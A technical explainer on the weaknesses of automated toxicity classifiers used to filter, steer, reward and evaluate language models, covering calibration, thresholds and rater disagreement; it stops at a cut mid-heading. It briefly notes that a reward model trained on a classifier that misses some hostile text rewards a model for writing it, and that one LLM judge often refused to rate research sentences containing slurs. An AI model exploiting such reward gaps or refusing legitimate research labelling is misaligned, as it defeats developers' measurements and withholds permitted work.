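# Weaknesses of automated toxicity classifiers in training and evaluating language models

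## What a toxicity classifier is and where it is used

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learned model that reads a text and returns a score for how likely people are to find it rude, disrespectful, hateful or abusive. News sites and social platforms adopted these classifiers to moderate comments. Developers of language models now use them too. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers use toxicity classifiers to filter the model's training text, steer the model away from abusive output, and measure how much abusive output remains.

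Toxicity classifiers score some harmless comments as toxic and some toxic comments as harmless. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and the classifier researchers use most. Perspective gave a high toxicity score to "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing", which the raters found harmless, and a low score to "Sounds like you're a no one who's gonna die bitter and alone and forgotten", which they found toxic. Neither comment contains a slur or a swear word, and both are among the 200 on which the raters and Perspective disagreed most.

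A toxicity classifier makes a false positive, or false alarm, when it flags a harmless text, and a false negative, or miss, when it passes a toxic one. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, calls these errors over-moderation and under-moderation.

Whether a classifier has made an error depends on how "toxic" is defined. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. This definition is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, and a classifier that detects one well may detect the other badly.

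### How a classifier is built

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the basic method for building a toxicity classifier, applied to personal attacks on Wikipedia. Perspective grew out of the collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation that produced the paper.

To collect text, Wulczyn and colleagues first drew 37,611 comments at random from Wikipedia's discussion pages, but most raters saw an attack in only 0.9% of them. Because a model learns little from so few examples, they added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. Most raters saw an attack in 16.9% of these. The finished set therefore has a much higher share of attacks than ordinary Wikipedia discussion.

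People then label the comments. At least ten crowd-workers judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment, and the researchers removed workers who got less than 70% of the test questions right. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) gave raters four options, from "Very Toxic" to "Not Toxic", with "Hard to Say" in between. Their Civil Comments dataset contains 1.8 million comments from online forums, and other researchers have since trained classifiers on it. Raters often disagree about the same comment, so someone has to decide how to combine their ratings into a single score.

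Suppose seven of ten raters call a comment an attack. Under a majority vote the target for training is 1, the same as for a comment that all ten condemned. The alternative is to use the fraction itself, 0.7. Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy between the target *y* and the score *s*,

−[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)],

which for a single comment is smallest when *s* equals *y*. The choice of target therefore changes what the score means. If a model learned from fractions, a score of 0.7 predicts that 70% of raters would call the text an attack. If it learned from majority votes, 0.7 is the probability that most raters would. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both, and fractions won even at predicting the majority's verdict. For their best type of model, the chance that a random attack outscored a random harmless comment (a measure called AUC) rose from 95.9% to 96.6%.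 The rank correlation between the scores and the share of raters who saw an attack rose more, from 0.59 to 0.68.

That model was a small neural network working on short runs of characters. Developers now usually take a pretrained text model and fine-tune it, continuing its training on the labelled comments. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw did this. Jigsaw pretrained a model to fill in deleted stretches of text, using an equal mix of web text in many languages and text from a corpus of some 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then fine-tuned the model on 38 million records that human raters had labelled. The model reads raw bytes and learns how to group them instead of looking words up in a fixed vocabulary, so a misspelt insult still resembles the original. Its last layer produces a number between 0 and 1.

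Someone has to pick the threshold above which a score counts as toxic, and thresholds vary a lot. Kumar and colleagues used 0.75, while much of the work on language models uses 0.5. A comment that the classifier scores at 0.6 is toxic under the second threshold but not the first.

Wulczyn and colleagues gave their model only the comment, without the author's history or the surrounding conversation, so that anyone could test it by typing in examples. Most classifiers of the period also worked on isolated text, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. Without context, a classifier gives a joke between friends the same score as the same words from a stranger.

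### The kinds of classifier in use

Perspective and Detoxify are classifiers trained on rated comments to return a toxicity score. Jigsaw's Perspective runs on Google's servers, covers 18 languages and also scores attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Users cannot inspect the model, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Detoxify is open software that anyone can download and run, and it covers seven languages. It was trained on data from three public competitions held by Jigsaw, so it carries over Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

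A moderation endpoint is a ready-made content check that a company offers as a service. OpenAI's is free and scores text in thirteen fixed categories, but it gives no overall toxicity score. Researchers who want a single number have to derive it from the category scores. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of toxic tweets and their removal, used the highest one. OpenAI can also change the model behind the endpoint while keeping the same name, which makes old results hard to reproduce.

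Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a text breaks a written policy. The policy goes into the prompt, so a user can change the definition of toxicity without retraining the model. But Hartmann and colleagues note in their review that whoever writes the prompt now decides what counts as toxic, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

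An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that the user prompts to label texts, without fine-tuning it for the task. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how stable such verdicts are, gives an example of a prompt that assigns the model the role of a toxicity judge, supplies a policy and the text, and specifies the answer format, either "toxic" or "not toxic" or a rating from 1 to 5. The policy covers coded language and ridicule, and states that academic discussion and direct quotes for analysis are not inherently toxic. A comment classifier cannot take such instructions. However, the two-label version of the prompt produces no score, so the user has no threshold to adjust.

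These tools are not interchangeable. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and at 0.72 with those from OpenAI's endpoint. Perspective and Detoxify share training data, which probably explains part of their closer match. A correlation of 0.72 means that the two sets of scores share only about half of their variance (0.72 squared is 0.52). Agreement between two classifiers is also weak evidence that either is right, particularly where both learned from the same raters.

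### Where a classifier touches a language model

A developer can apply a classifier before training, during generation to steer what the model writes, or after generation. In the DeepMind study *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) did all three with a model of 1.4 billion parameters.

To filter training data, the developer scores every document in the corpus before training and drops those above a threshold, including any that the classifier wrongly flags. Welbl and colleagues did this with Perspective on C4, a large corpus of web text. A threshold of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%.

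Steering uses the score to influence the output. In the simplest version, the developer samples several continuations and keeps the one that scores lowest. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four, stopped as soon as one scored below 0.01, and otherwise returned the lowest-scoring one. They also tried PPLM, a method that applies a small toxicity classifier to the language model's internal activations and shifts them towards lower predicted toxicity, while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. Neither method changes the model's weights.

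A developer can use a toxicity classifier in reinforcement learning by giving the model a higher reward when its text gets a lower toxicity score. Training makes such text more probable, so the classifier's errors affect what the model learns. If the classifier reliably misses a kind of hostile text, the model gets full reward for writing it.

The last use is grading, in which the model writes many texts and the developer reports how the classifier scored them. Grading is more common in research than filtering. In their review, Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

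The same classifier can serve in more than one of these roles. Welbl and colleagues evaluated model outputs with Perspective, so they trained a separate classifier on Civil Comments to choose among outputs. But they also filtered the training data with Perspective, because it came closest to the target of the automatic evaluation. Using the same classifier for filtering and evaluation is likely to lower the toxicity score, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that the model has improved.

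### The RealToxicityPrompts procedure

Much of this grading follows *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a test that uses about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from a corpus of web pages with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, since a random sample would have contained few toxic ones. They used the first half of each sentence, about twelve tokens on average, as the prompt. Around 22,000 of the prompts score 0.5 or more on their own, and the researchers report results for these toxic prompts separately.

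The model under test then writes 25 continuations of each prompt, by random sampling and with at most 20 tokens each. Perspective scores every continuation. Two metrics come out of this:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. (Gehman and colleagues also count a score of exactly 0.5.)

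On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 0.48. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. GPT-3 had almost the same scores, though it is more than a thousand times larger than the version of GPT-2 tested.

The 0.48 for GPT-2 is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5. It describes the worst of many attempts, and the share of all continuations that are toxic is much lower. If every continuation had the same chance *p* of scoring above 0.5, the chance of at least one in 25 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵, which is 0.48 when *p* is about 2.6%. Prompts differ, so the average rate is probably somewhat higher than that.

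The same arithmetic magnifies false alarms. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but a classifier wrongly flags 1% of its continuations. If these errors are independent, 22% of the prompts will have at least one false alarm, giving the model a probability of toxicity of 0.22.

Developers also measure toxicity in different ways. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on one of its large language models, uses the same prompts and classifier but compares the toxicity of each continuation with that of its prompt. The toxicity of the model's continuations closely tracked that of the prompts. This result is useful, but it can't be compared with the figures for GPT-2.

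### Precision, recall and base rate

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, so misses lower it. The base rate is the true share of toxic texts in the set. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, even though the base rate is a property of the texts rather than the classifier.

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones, and we run it on 10,000 texts from each of three sources. The classifier is imaginary, but the base rates are real. Wulczyn and colleagues measured the two Wikipedia rates, counting only personal attacks, and Borkan and colleagues measured the Civil Comments rate.

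| Source of the 10,000 texts | Base rate | Toxic texts flagged | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Wikipedia comments | 0.9% | 72 | 18 | 198 | 27% | 80% |
| Civil Comments | 8% | 640 | 160 | 184 | 78% | 80% |
| Wikipedia comments around a block | 16.9% | 1,352 | 338 | 166 | 89% | 80% |

With the same classifier and threshold, almost nine in ten flags are correct on the comments around a block, compared with slightly more than one in four on the random comments. A developer who tests a classifier on a set with a lot of abuse and then runs it on ordinary web text should expect accuracy among flagged comments to be closer to the lower figure.

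The share of texts that a classifier flags is also a poor estimate of the base rate. On the random comments, the imaginary classifier flags 270 texts, three times the 90 that are toxic. Welbl and colleagues give 0.6% as the share of toxic documents in C4, but they counted documents that Perspective scored at 0.5 or above, and the true share could be lower or higher. Detoxifying a model also lowers the base rate of its output, so false alarms make up a growing share of the remaining flags unless they fall just as fast.

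## Choosing a classifier and reading its score

Every toxicity classifier has a definition of toxicity built into its training labels, so a developer should first check that this definition matches what they want to measure. The published definition may not be the one the raters used.

Perspective API's public definition counts a comment as toxic only if it is rude or unreasonable and is also likely to drive someone away. But Hartmann and colleagues point out in their review that Jigsaw's instructions let raters call a comment toxic if it met either condition. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the 2017 post that announced Perspective, also treats these as alternatives, describing the score as a comment's similarity to comments that people called toxic or likely to make someone leave.

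This changes the label on a lot of ordinary text. A crude joke that everyone in a thread enjoys is rude but drives nobody away. Polite corrections of every small mistake a newcomer makes may drive the newcomer away without being rude. Neither meets both conditions, but a rater following the instructions could label either toxic. Perspective was trained on those labels, so its scores follow the looser definition.

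Toxic comments also may not drive people away in general. The same comment can repel some readers and attract others. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

### Using a toxicity score to measure something else

Researchers often use toxicity scores to study hate speech or political incivility, which are different things. "This bus timetable is a load of crap" is rude but attacks no group. A politely worded essay arguing that a religious minority is unfit to vote does disparage a group. A good toxicity classifier could score the first above the second, which is the wrong order for a study of hate speech. Some researchers use Perspective's identity attack score instead and acknowledge that it is only a proxy. Hartmann and colleagues are more worried about papers that use the toxicity score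 to study hate speech, incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning that it measures something different.

For political incivility, the gap is large. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), whose results Hartmann and colleagues report, compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of whether the tweets were uncivil. They tried every threshold, and the best F1 was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall into one number,

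F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it is 1 for a perfect classifier. An F1 of 0.33 could mean that only a third of the flagged tweets were uncivil and that Perspective found only a third of the uncivil ones. If Perspective had found 90% of them, only about one flag in five would have been correct. F1 also depends on how common incivility is in the sample, so the figure would differ for other tweets. But because 0.33 was the best result at any threshold, the researchers could not have fixed the problem by choosing a better one.

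Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about news in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*. They had people rate the civility of American news and found toxicity models, with Perspective as the example, inadequate for analysing incivility in it.

With a guard model or an LLM judge, the user can write the definition into the prompt. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025), a study of politicians' tweets, includes a prompt that instructs OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate incivility from 0 to 3 and to ignore whether the politician's claim is true. Criticism of policies or parties scores 0 if it contains no insults, contempt or profanity. Swearing used only for emphasis scores 1, and when the model is unsure between two scores, it should choose the lower one. These rules settle questions that Perspective's one-sentence definition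 leaves open. Readers can see the rules, and if they disagree with one, they can rewrite it and run the test again.

### What a score of 0.9 means

Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities, which would mean that 90% of the texts that score 0.9 are toxic. On this reading, the score measures how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe it is. A mild insult that every rater recognises as toxic can therefore score higher than a threat that raters disagree about.

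Hartmann and colleagues object that the scores do not correspond to any real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalises them against a dataset in which half the texts are toxic. Almost no real collection of text has such a high proportion of toxic texts.

A score can be an accurate probability for a half-toxic dataset and much too high for a collection with few toxic texts. Suppose that in the half-toxic dataset, nine of every ten texts that score 0.9 are toxic. A collection in which only 1% of texts are toxic has 99 harmless texts for every toxic one. If the classifier scores each kind of text as it did before, 99 harmless texts now score 0.9 for every nine toxic texts that do. The probability that a text with this score is toxic is therefore 9 in 108, or about 0.08.

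In general, if *p* is the score and *b* is the base rate in the new collection, the corrected probability is

*p′* = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)).

In the half-toxic dataset, a text is as likely to be toxic as harmless before scoring, so the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) reflect only the evidence in the text. To apply Bayes' rule to a new collection, we multiply those odds by *b*/(1 − *b*), the odds that a randomly chosen text in that collection is toxic, and convert the result to a probability.

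| Score | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

If *b* is the base rate of toxic text, a text is more likely to be toxic than harmless only if its score is above 1 − *b*. At a base rate of 1%, that means a score above 0.99.

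The formula assumes that toxic texts get the same spread of scores in the new collection as in the half-toxic dataset, and that harmless texts do too. This will often be false. Perspective was trained on forum comments, and Welbl and colleagues note that language model output is outside its training domain. If a developer has already removed the most obvious abuse, the remaining toxic texts will also tend to score lower than typical ones. The formula also needs the base rate, which nobody knows until people have rated a sample.

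Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They drew 1,000 of them, 50 from each of 20 equal intervals on Perspective's scale, and had five trained annotators judge each one. When a tweet scored about 0.7, the probability that most annotators found it toxic was only about 0.2.

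The raw scores were far too high, as the formula predicts. But the formula turns a score of 0.7 into 0.2 only if about one tweet in ten was toxic, and the real share was almost certainly lower. No annotator marked more than 103 of the 1,000 sampled tweets as toxic, and high-scoring tweets were far more common in the sample than in the whole collection. About 30% of the sample scored above 0.7, compared with only ten of the roughly 3,700 tweets directed at one candidate, Ivan Lewis. If the base rate was 1%, the formula would turn 0.7 into 0.02, about a tenth of what the annotators' judgements implied. The formula corrects scores in the right direction, but the size of the correction can be very wrong, so it is best used as a warning before any labelled data exist.

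With labelled data, a developer can directly measure how the score relates to probability. Vidgen and colleagues recommend running the classifier on the texts of interest, sampling evenly across the scores, and having people label the sample using the classifier's original guidelines. The developer then fits a curve from score to probability. One standard method, isotonic regression, finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises.

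To test this, the researchers fitted a curve to 80% of the labelled tweets and applied it to the rest. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless). The raw scores had an error of 0.25, no better than answering 0.5 for every tweet, and recalibration reduced it to 0.06. The raw scores still ranked tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899. Recalibration does not change the ranking, so it cannot help a classifier that scores harmless texts above toxic ones.

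Recalibration can also show that a classifier is unsuitable. Vidgen and colleagues recalibrated a hate speech classifier that other researchers had trained on tweets found by keyword. Even at its highest scores, the probability that annotators saw hate was at most 0.4, so a user who treated those scores as near-certain would have been wrong most of the time.

### Why a fixed threshold gets less reliable as a model improves

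A classifier's precision, the share of flagged texts that are actually toxic, falls as a language model improves, because toxic texts become rarer. Suppose a developer scores 10,000 texts from a model with a classifier that flags 90% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones. The developer then improves the model twice, each time reducing the share of toxic texts to a tenth of what it was, and keeps the same classifier and threshold.

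| Base rate | Toxic texts | Toxic texts flagged | False alarms | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 1,350 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | about 509 | about 2% |

The share of correct flags falls from two in three at first to about one in 57 by the end, even though the classifier is still just as good at telling toxic text from harmless text.

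The model now writes a hundredth as much toxic text as before, but the share of its texts that the classifier flags has only fallen from 13.5% to 5.1%. Further progress would barely lower that share, because the classifier would flag about 5% of the texts from a model that never wrote anything toxic. A developer who used this score to compare two models that rarely write toxic text would mostly be comparing how often the classifier wrongly flags each one.

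Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer harmless texts, but the reduction has to be large. To get back to 67% precision at a base rate of 0.1% while still catching 90% of toxic texts, the classifier could flag only about 0.045% of harmless texts, less than a hundredth of the original rate. In practice, a higher threshold also misses more toxic texts.

A fixed threshold becomes less trustworthy as the model improves, unless the harmless texts also become easier for the classifier to recognise. Welbl and colleagues found that human raters disagreed more often with Perspective's high scores after strong detoxification, so that improvement in recognition cannot be assumed. A threshold validated on an early version of a model needs checking again on later ones.

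### Seven systems on the same sentences

The choice of classifier can matter as much as the choice of threshold. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave the same English sentences to seven systems: moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, four LLM judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective. The four judges date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for their successors.

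The researchers built the sentences from parts. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society". Some sentences stopped there, and others continued with one of 70 endings, which ranged from a vague demand for action to a call for violence. The researchers used every combination, which produced 958,500 hateful sentences, or 7,668 per group. (The paper lists 55 hostile phrases, but these totals imply 54.) Another 378,750 or so sentences were positive or neutral. Since every group appeared in the same sentences, any difference in how one system scored two groups must come from the group's name.

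The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint to 0.514 for Perspective. Mistral's endpoint scored nearly every sentence close to the top of the scale, and the middle half of its scores covered a range of just 0.014. For OpenAI's endpoint, the middle half covered a range of 0.747, so it scored some of these sentences as clear hate speech and others as close to harmless.

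The systems were most consistent on sentences about sexual orientation, gender and race, and least consistent on groups defined by education, class or a shared interest (animal rights activists, for example). For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2. Fasching and Lelkes single out "woke people" and "Christians" as striking cases, and the table gives six systems' average scores for both.

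| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's endpoint gave almost twice the score when the target was Christians rather than "woke" people, while Mistral's endpoint barely distinguished between the two groups. Which system is right depends on the definition of hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes define it as disparaging people for protected characteristics such as race or gender, and being "woke" isn't usually one of those. A low score for sentences targeting "woke" people may therefore be correct under a narrow definition, but it would be wrong for a developer who wants to catch hostility towards any group.

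The positive sentences produced even larger gaps. When the sentences praised "alt-right members", Mistral's endpoint gave an average of 0.957 and GPT-4o gave 0.000. When they praised Black people but used a slur for them, the slur was enough for a high hate score from Claude (averages between 0.855 and 0.998) but not from OpenAI's endpoint (between 0.018 and 0.142).

The scores differ partly because the systems measure different things. The endpoints return their confidence that a text breaks a rule, and Perspective returns a toxicity score. The four judges were prompted to rate severity from 1 (no hate speech) to 10 (extreme hate speech). An average of 0.94 from one system and 0.51 from another therefore does not mean that the first rated the sentences almost twice as hateful.

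The systems' yes-or-no verdicts avoid this problem, but they also differ. Neither OpenAI nor Mistral explains how it chose its threshold, so Fasching and Lelkes inferred cut-offs of about 0.40 for OpenAI's endpoint and 0.629 for Mistral's from the data. If a text scored 0.5 on both, only OpenAI's would flag it. The judges had no fixed cut-off. For example, Mistral Large began to flag sentences about Christians at around 0.4, but flagged sentences with slurs for Black people only above 0.6. Its results are the least certain of the seven, because it often refused to rate sentences with slurs.

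The wording of the prompt does not seem to explain the disagreement. Before the main test, the researchers tried ten prompts, some of which included a definition of hate speech, on 1,000 potentially harmful sentences. Each judge gave nearly the same answers whichever prompt it received, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), but the judges still disagreed with each other. This is a reason to be cautious about putting the definition in the prompt, since a model may keep applying its own idea of hate speech. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ten ways of asking about hate speech are a milder test than, say, a policy that permits slurs in friendly conversation.

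Nobody rated the constructed sentences for the study, so the results show that the systems disagree but leave open the most important question, which is which ones are wrong. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the systems with human perceptions. The sentences contain no irony, coded language or conversation, and real abuse rarely follows a template. The study also weights every group equally, including Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan, so the averages are a poor guide to how often two systems would disagree on an ordinary day's comments.

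The correlations in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* suggest better agreement on real tweets. But two classifiers can have a high correlation even if one always scores 0.3 higher than the other, and they would then flag very different numbers of texts at the same threshold. Developers who want to swap one classifier for another should compare both scores and flags on their own texts.

### What to record

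Anyone who reports a toxicity result should record the definition of toxicity, the classifier version, the threshold and the reason for it, and the length and language of the texts. A different definition, version or threshold can change the result even if the texts stay the same, and length and language can also affect it.

Recording the definition used by a guard model or an LLM judge means publishing the whole prompt. Researchers should also give the classifier's exact version. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* gives both the prompt and the dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, so another researcher knows which model to run. Fasching and Lelkes used OpenAI's endpoint under the name "omni-moderation-latest", which does not identify a version. Perspective offered no fixed versions and Jigsaw retrained it without notice, so the date of each query is the best substitute.

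The choice of threshold should be justified by the texts at hand, ideally by showing that it reaches the precision or recall the task needs on a labelled sample of them. The provider's recommendation is a weak reason, partly because it is not stable. Vidgen and colleagues give Perspective's recommended threshold as 0.8, and later work gives it as 0.7. For Ivan Lewis, the candidate with ten tweets above 0.7, using 0.8 instead would have removed eight of the ten and changed when the abuse against him seemed to happen.

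Very long and very short texts can both get misleading scores. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention, so the score for a whole web page covered only about the first 80 words. The 20-token limit in RealToxicityPrompts can cut a word in half, and Welbl and colleagues found that a harmless word cut off after "ass" can trigger the classifier. Twenty tokens can also be too few for a person to judge. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective's scores tended to agree better with human ratings when they used longer continuations and dropped unfinished sentences.

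Language can have a larger effect than any of these. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with Perspective, then machine-translated them into English and scored them again. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in translation. Machine translation might have softened the insults, so the researchers ran the same check on Italian tweets, whose scores hardly changed in English. Italian tweets scored higher when translated into German, and summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are rarely abusive in any language, also scored higher in German. Researchers who used one threshold for both languages would have concluded that German speakers were far more abusive than English speakers, when most of the difference could have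 come from the classifier.

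## Checking the classifier against human raters

To check a classifier, a developer has people rate a sample of texts and compares their ratings with the classifier's scores. Sometimes the raters agree with each other but not with the classifier. For example, Perspective gave a high toxicity score to "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing", which people found harmless. Mismatches can also occur because the raters disagree among themselves, in which case any score the classifier gives will contradict some of them.

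Better training can bring a classifier closer to human judgement only where people agree. A developer should therefore measure how much the raters agree before deciding how many of the mismatches to blame on the classifier.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

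*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of ratings of the same text that differ. *D*ₑ is the expected disagreement, the share that would differ if we drew the pairs at random from all the ratings in the dataset. Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative if they agree less often. For ratings on a scale, the formula can also count 1 versus 5 as a larger disagreement than 1 versus 2.

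Suppose three people rate four comments.

| Comment | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | toxic | toxic | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | toxic | toxic | harmless | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | toxic | harmless | harmless | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | harmless | harmless | harmless | 0 of 3 |

Four of the twelve pairs differ, so *D*ₒ is 0.333. Six of the twelve ratings are "toxic" and six are "harmless". Whichever rating we draw first, six of the remaining eleven differ from it, so *D*ₑ is 6/11, or 0.545. Alpha is 1 − 0.333/0.545, which is 0.39.

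Now suppose that all three raters had found comment 1 harmless and only one had found comment 2 toxic. Four of the twelve pairs still differ, but only two of the twelve ratings are now "toxic", so two random ratings would differ 30% of the time and alpha falls to −0.10. Most of the raters' agreement now comes from nearly every answer being "harmless".

If 1% of the texts in a sample of ordinary web text are toxic, raters can give the same label to almost every text and still have a low alpha if they rarely agree on which few are toxic. An alpha measured on a sample with a lot of abuse therefore doesn't carry over to a sample with little.

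Alpha varies widely across toxicity and related tasks. Omar, Dror and colleagues calculated it for 20 datasets in *ALTRA-TEST* (2026). It was 0.20 for the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-350), 0.53 for the severity of hate speech (Measuring-Hate-Speech) and 0.72 for the severity of abuse in conversations with chatbots (ConvAbuse). For comparison, people who sorted photographs into ten categories reached 0.88. The datasets differ in their texts, questions and raters, so the figures don't show that abuse is inherently easier to judge than hate speech.

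### Why raters disagree

Alpha doesn't distinguish careless raters from careful ones who hold different values. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, make this distinction by asking whether a disagreement would shrink if raters had more context, expertise or time. They treat disagreements that would shrink as noise, and attribute the rest to different opinions about what is toxic.

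When raters disagree because the instructions are unclear, a developer can reduce the disagreement by clarifying them, for example by stating whether a comment must be both rude and likely to drive people away to count as toxic. Raters who see only an insult may also disagree because they imagine different conversations around it, and showing them the real conversation would often resolve the disagreement.

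Recruiting crowd-workers adds more noise to the ratings. Zhang and colleagues report that some workers outside the United States claim to be American to get better-paid tasks and then misunderstand American expressions. Other raters rush or give every text the same label.

Some disagreements between raters come from their identity, beliefs and experience, and better instructions won't remove them. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, raters from 50 countries scored the same social media comments, and their nationality significantly affected how hateful they found the comments. Kumar and colleagues found that people's own experiences of harassment influenced their ratings. Opinions also change over time, so a person may rate the same comment differently a few years later.

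A developer can estimate the noise in human ratings by having raters judge some of the texts twice, a few weeks apart. If raters contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other, much of the disagreement is probably noise. If each rater is consistent but they still disagree with each other, they probably have different opinions.

### How much beliefs matter

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured how raters' beliefs relate to their ratings. The researchers had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. They gave no definition of toxicity because they wanted the raters' own views. Five posts expressed anti-Black views without swearing, five contained swear words but attacked nobody, and five were in African American English. The raters then answered questions about their politics, identity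 and attitudes.

The table shows how some of these characteristics correlated with ratings of the anti-Black posts.

| Rater characteristic | Correlation with "offensive" | Correlation with "racist" |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
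| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |

The racist beliefs scale covers resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. Scores on this scale account for about a quarter of the variation in how offensive people found the posts (a correlation of −0.51). Race accounts for only about 1% of the variation, with Black raters giving the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters 3.59. Recruiting a racially balanced group of raters therefore does not necessarily balance the beliefs that affect the labels.

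Ratings of vulgar posts followed a different pattern. Raters who valued tradition found these posts more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), as did conservatives (0.17). The same person can therefore be strict about swearing and lenient about racism, so a developer can't correct for differences between raters by treating some as harsh and others as mild. Conservative raters also tended to rate posts in African American English as more racist, so the effect of dialect on labels may depend partly on who the raters are.

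Fifteen hand-picked posts are a narrow basis for conclusions, so Sap and colleagues ran a second study in which 173 raters judged 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive and less racist, though the associations were weaker.

The researchers also used these posts to check whose ratings Perspective matched best. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This is weak evidence that Perspective reflects the first group's views, because both correlations are small, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and Perspective scores toxicity rather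 than racism. Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot.

### When 104 people rate every text

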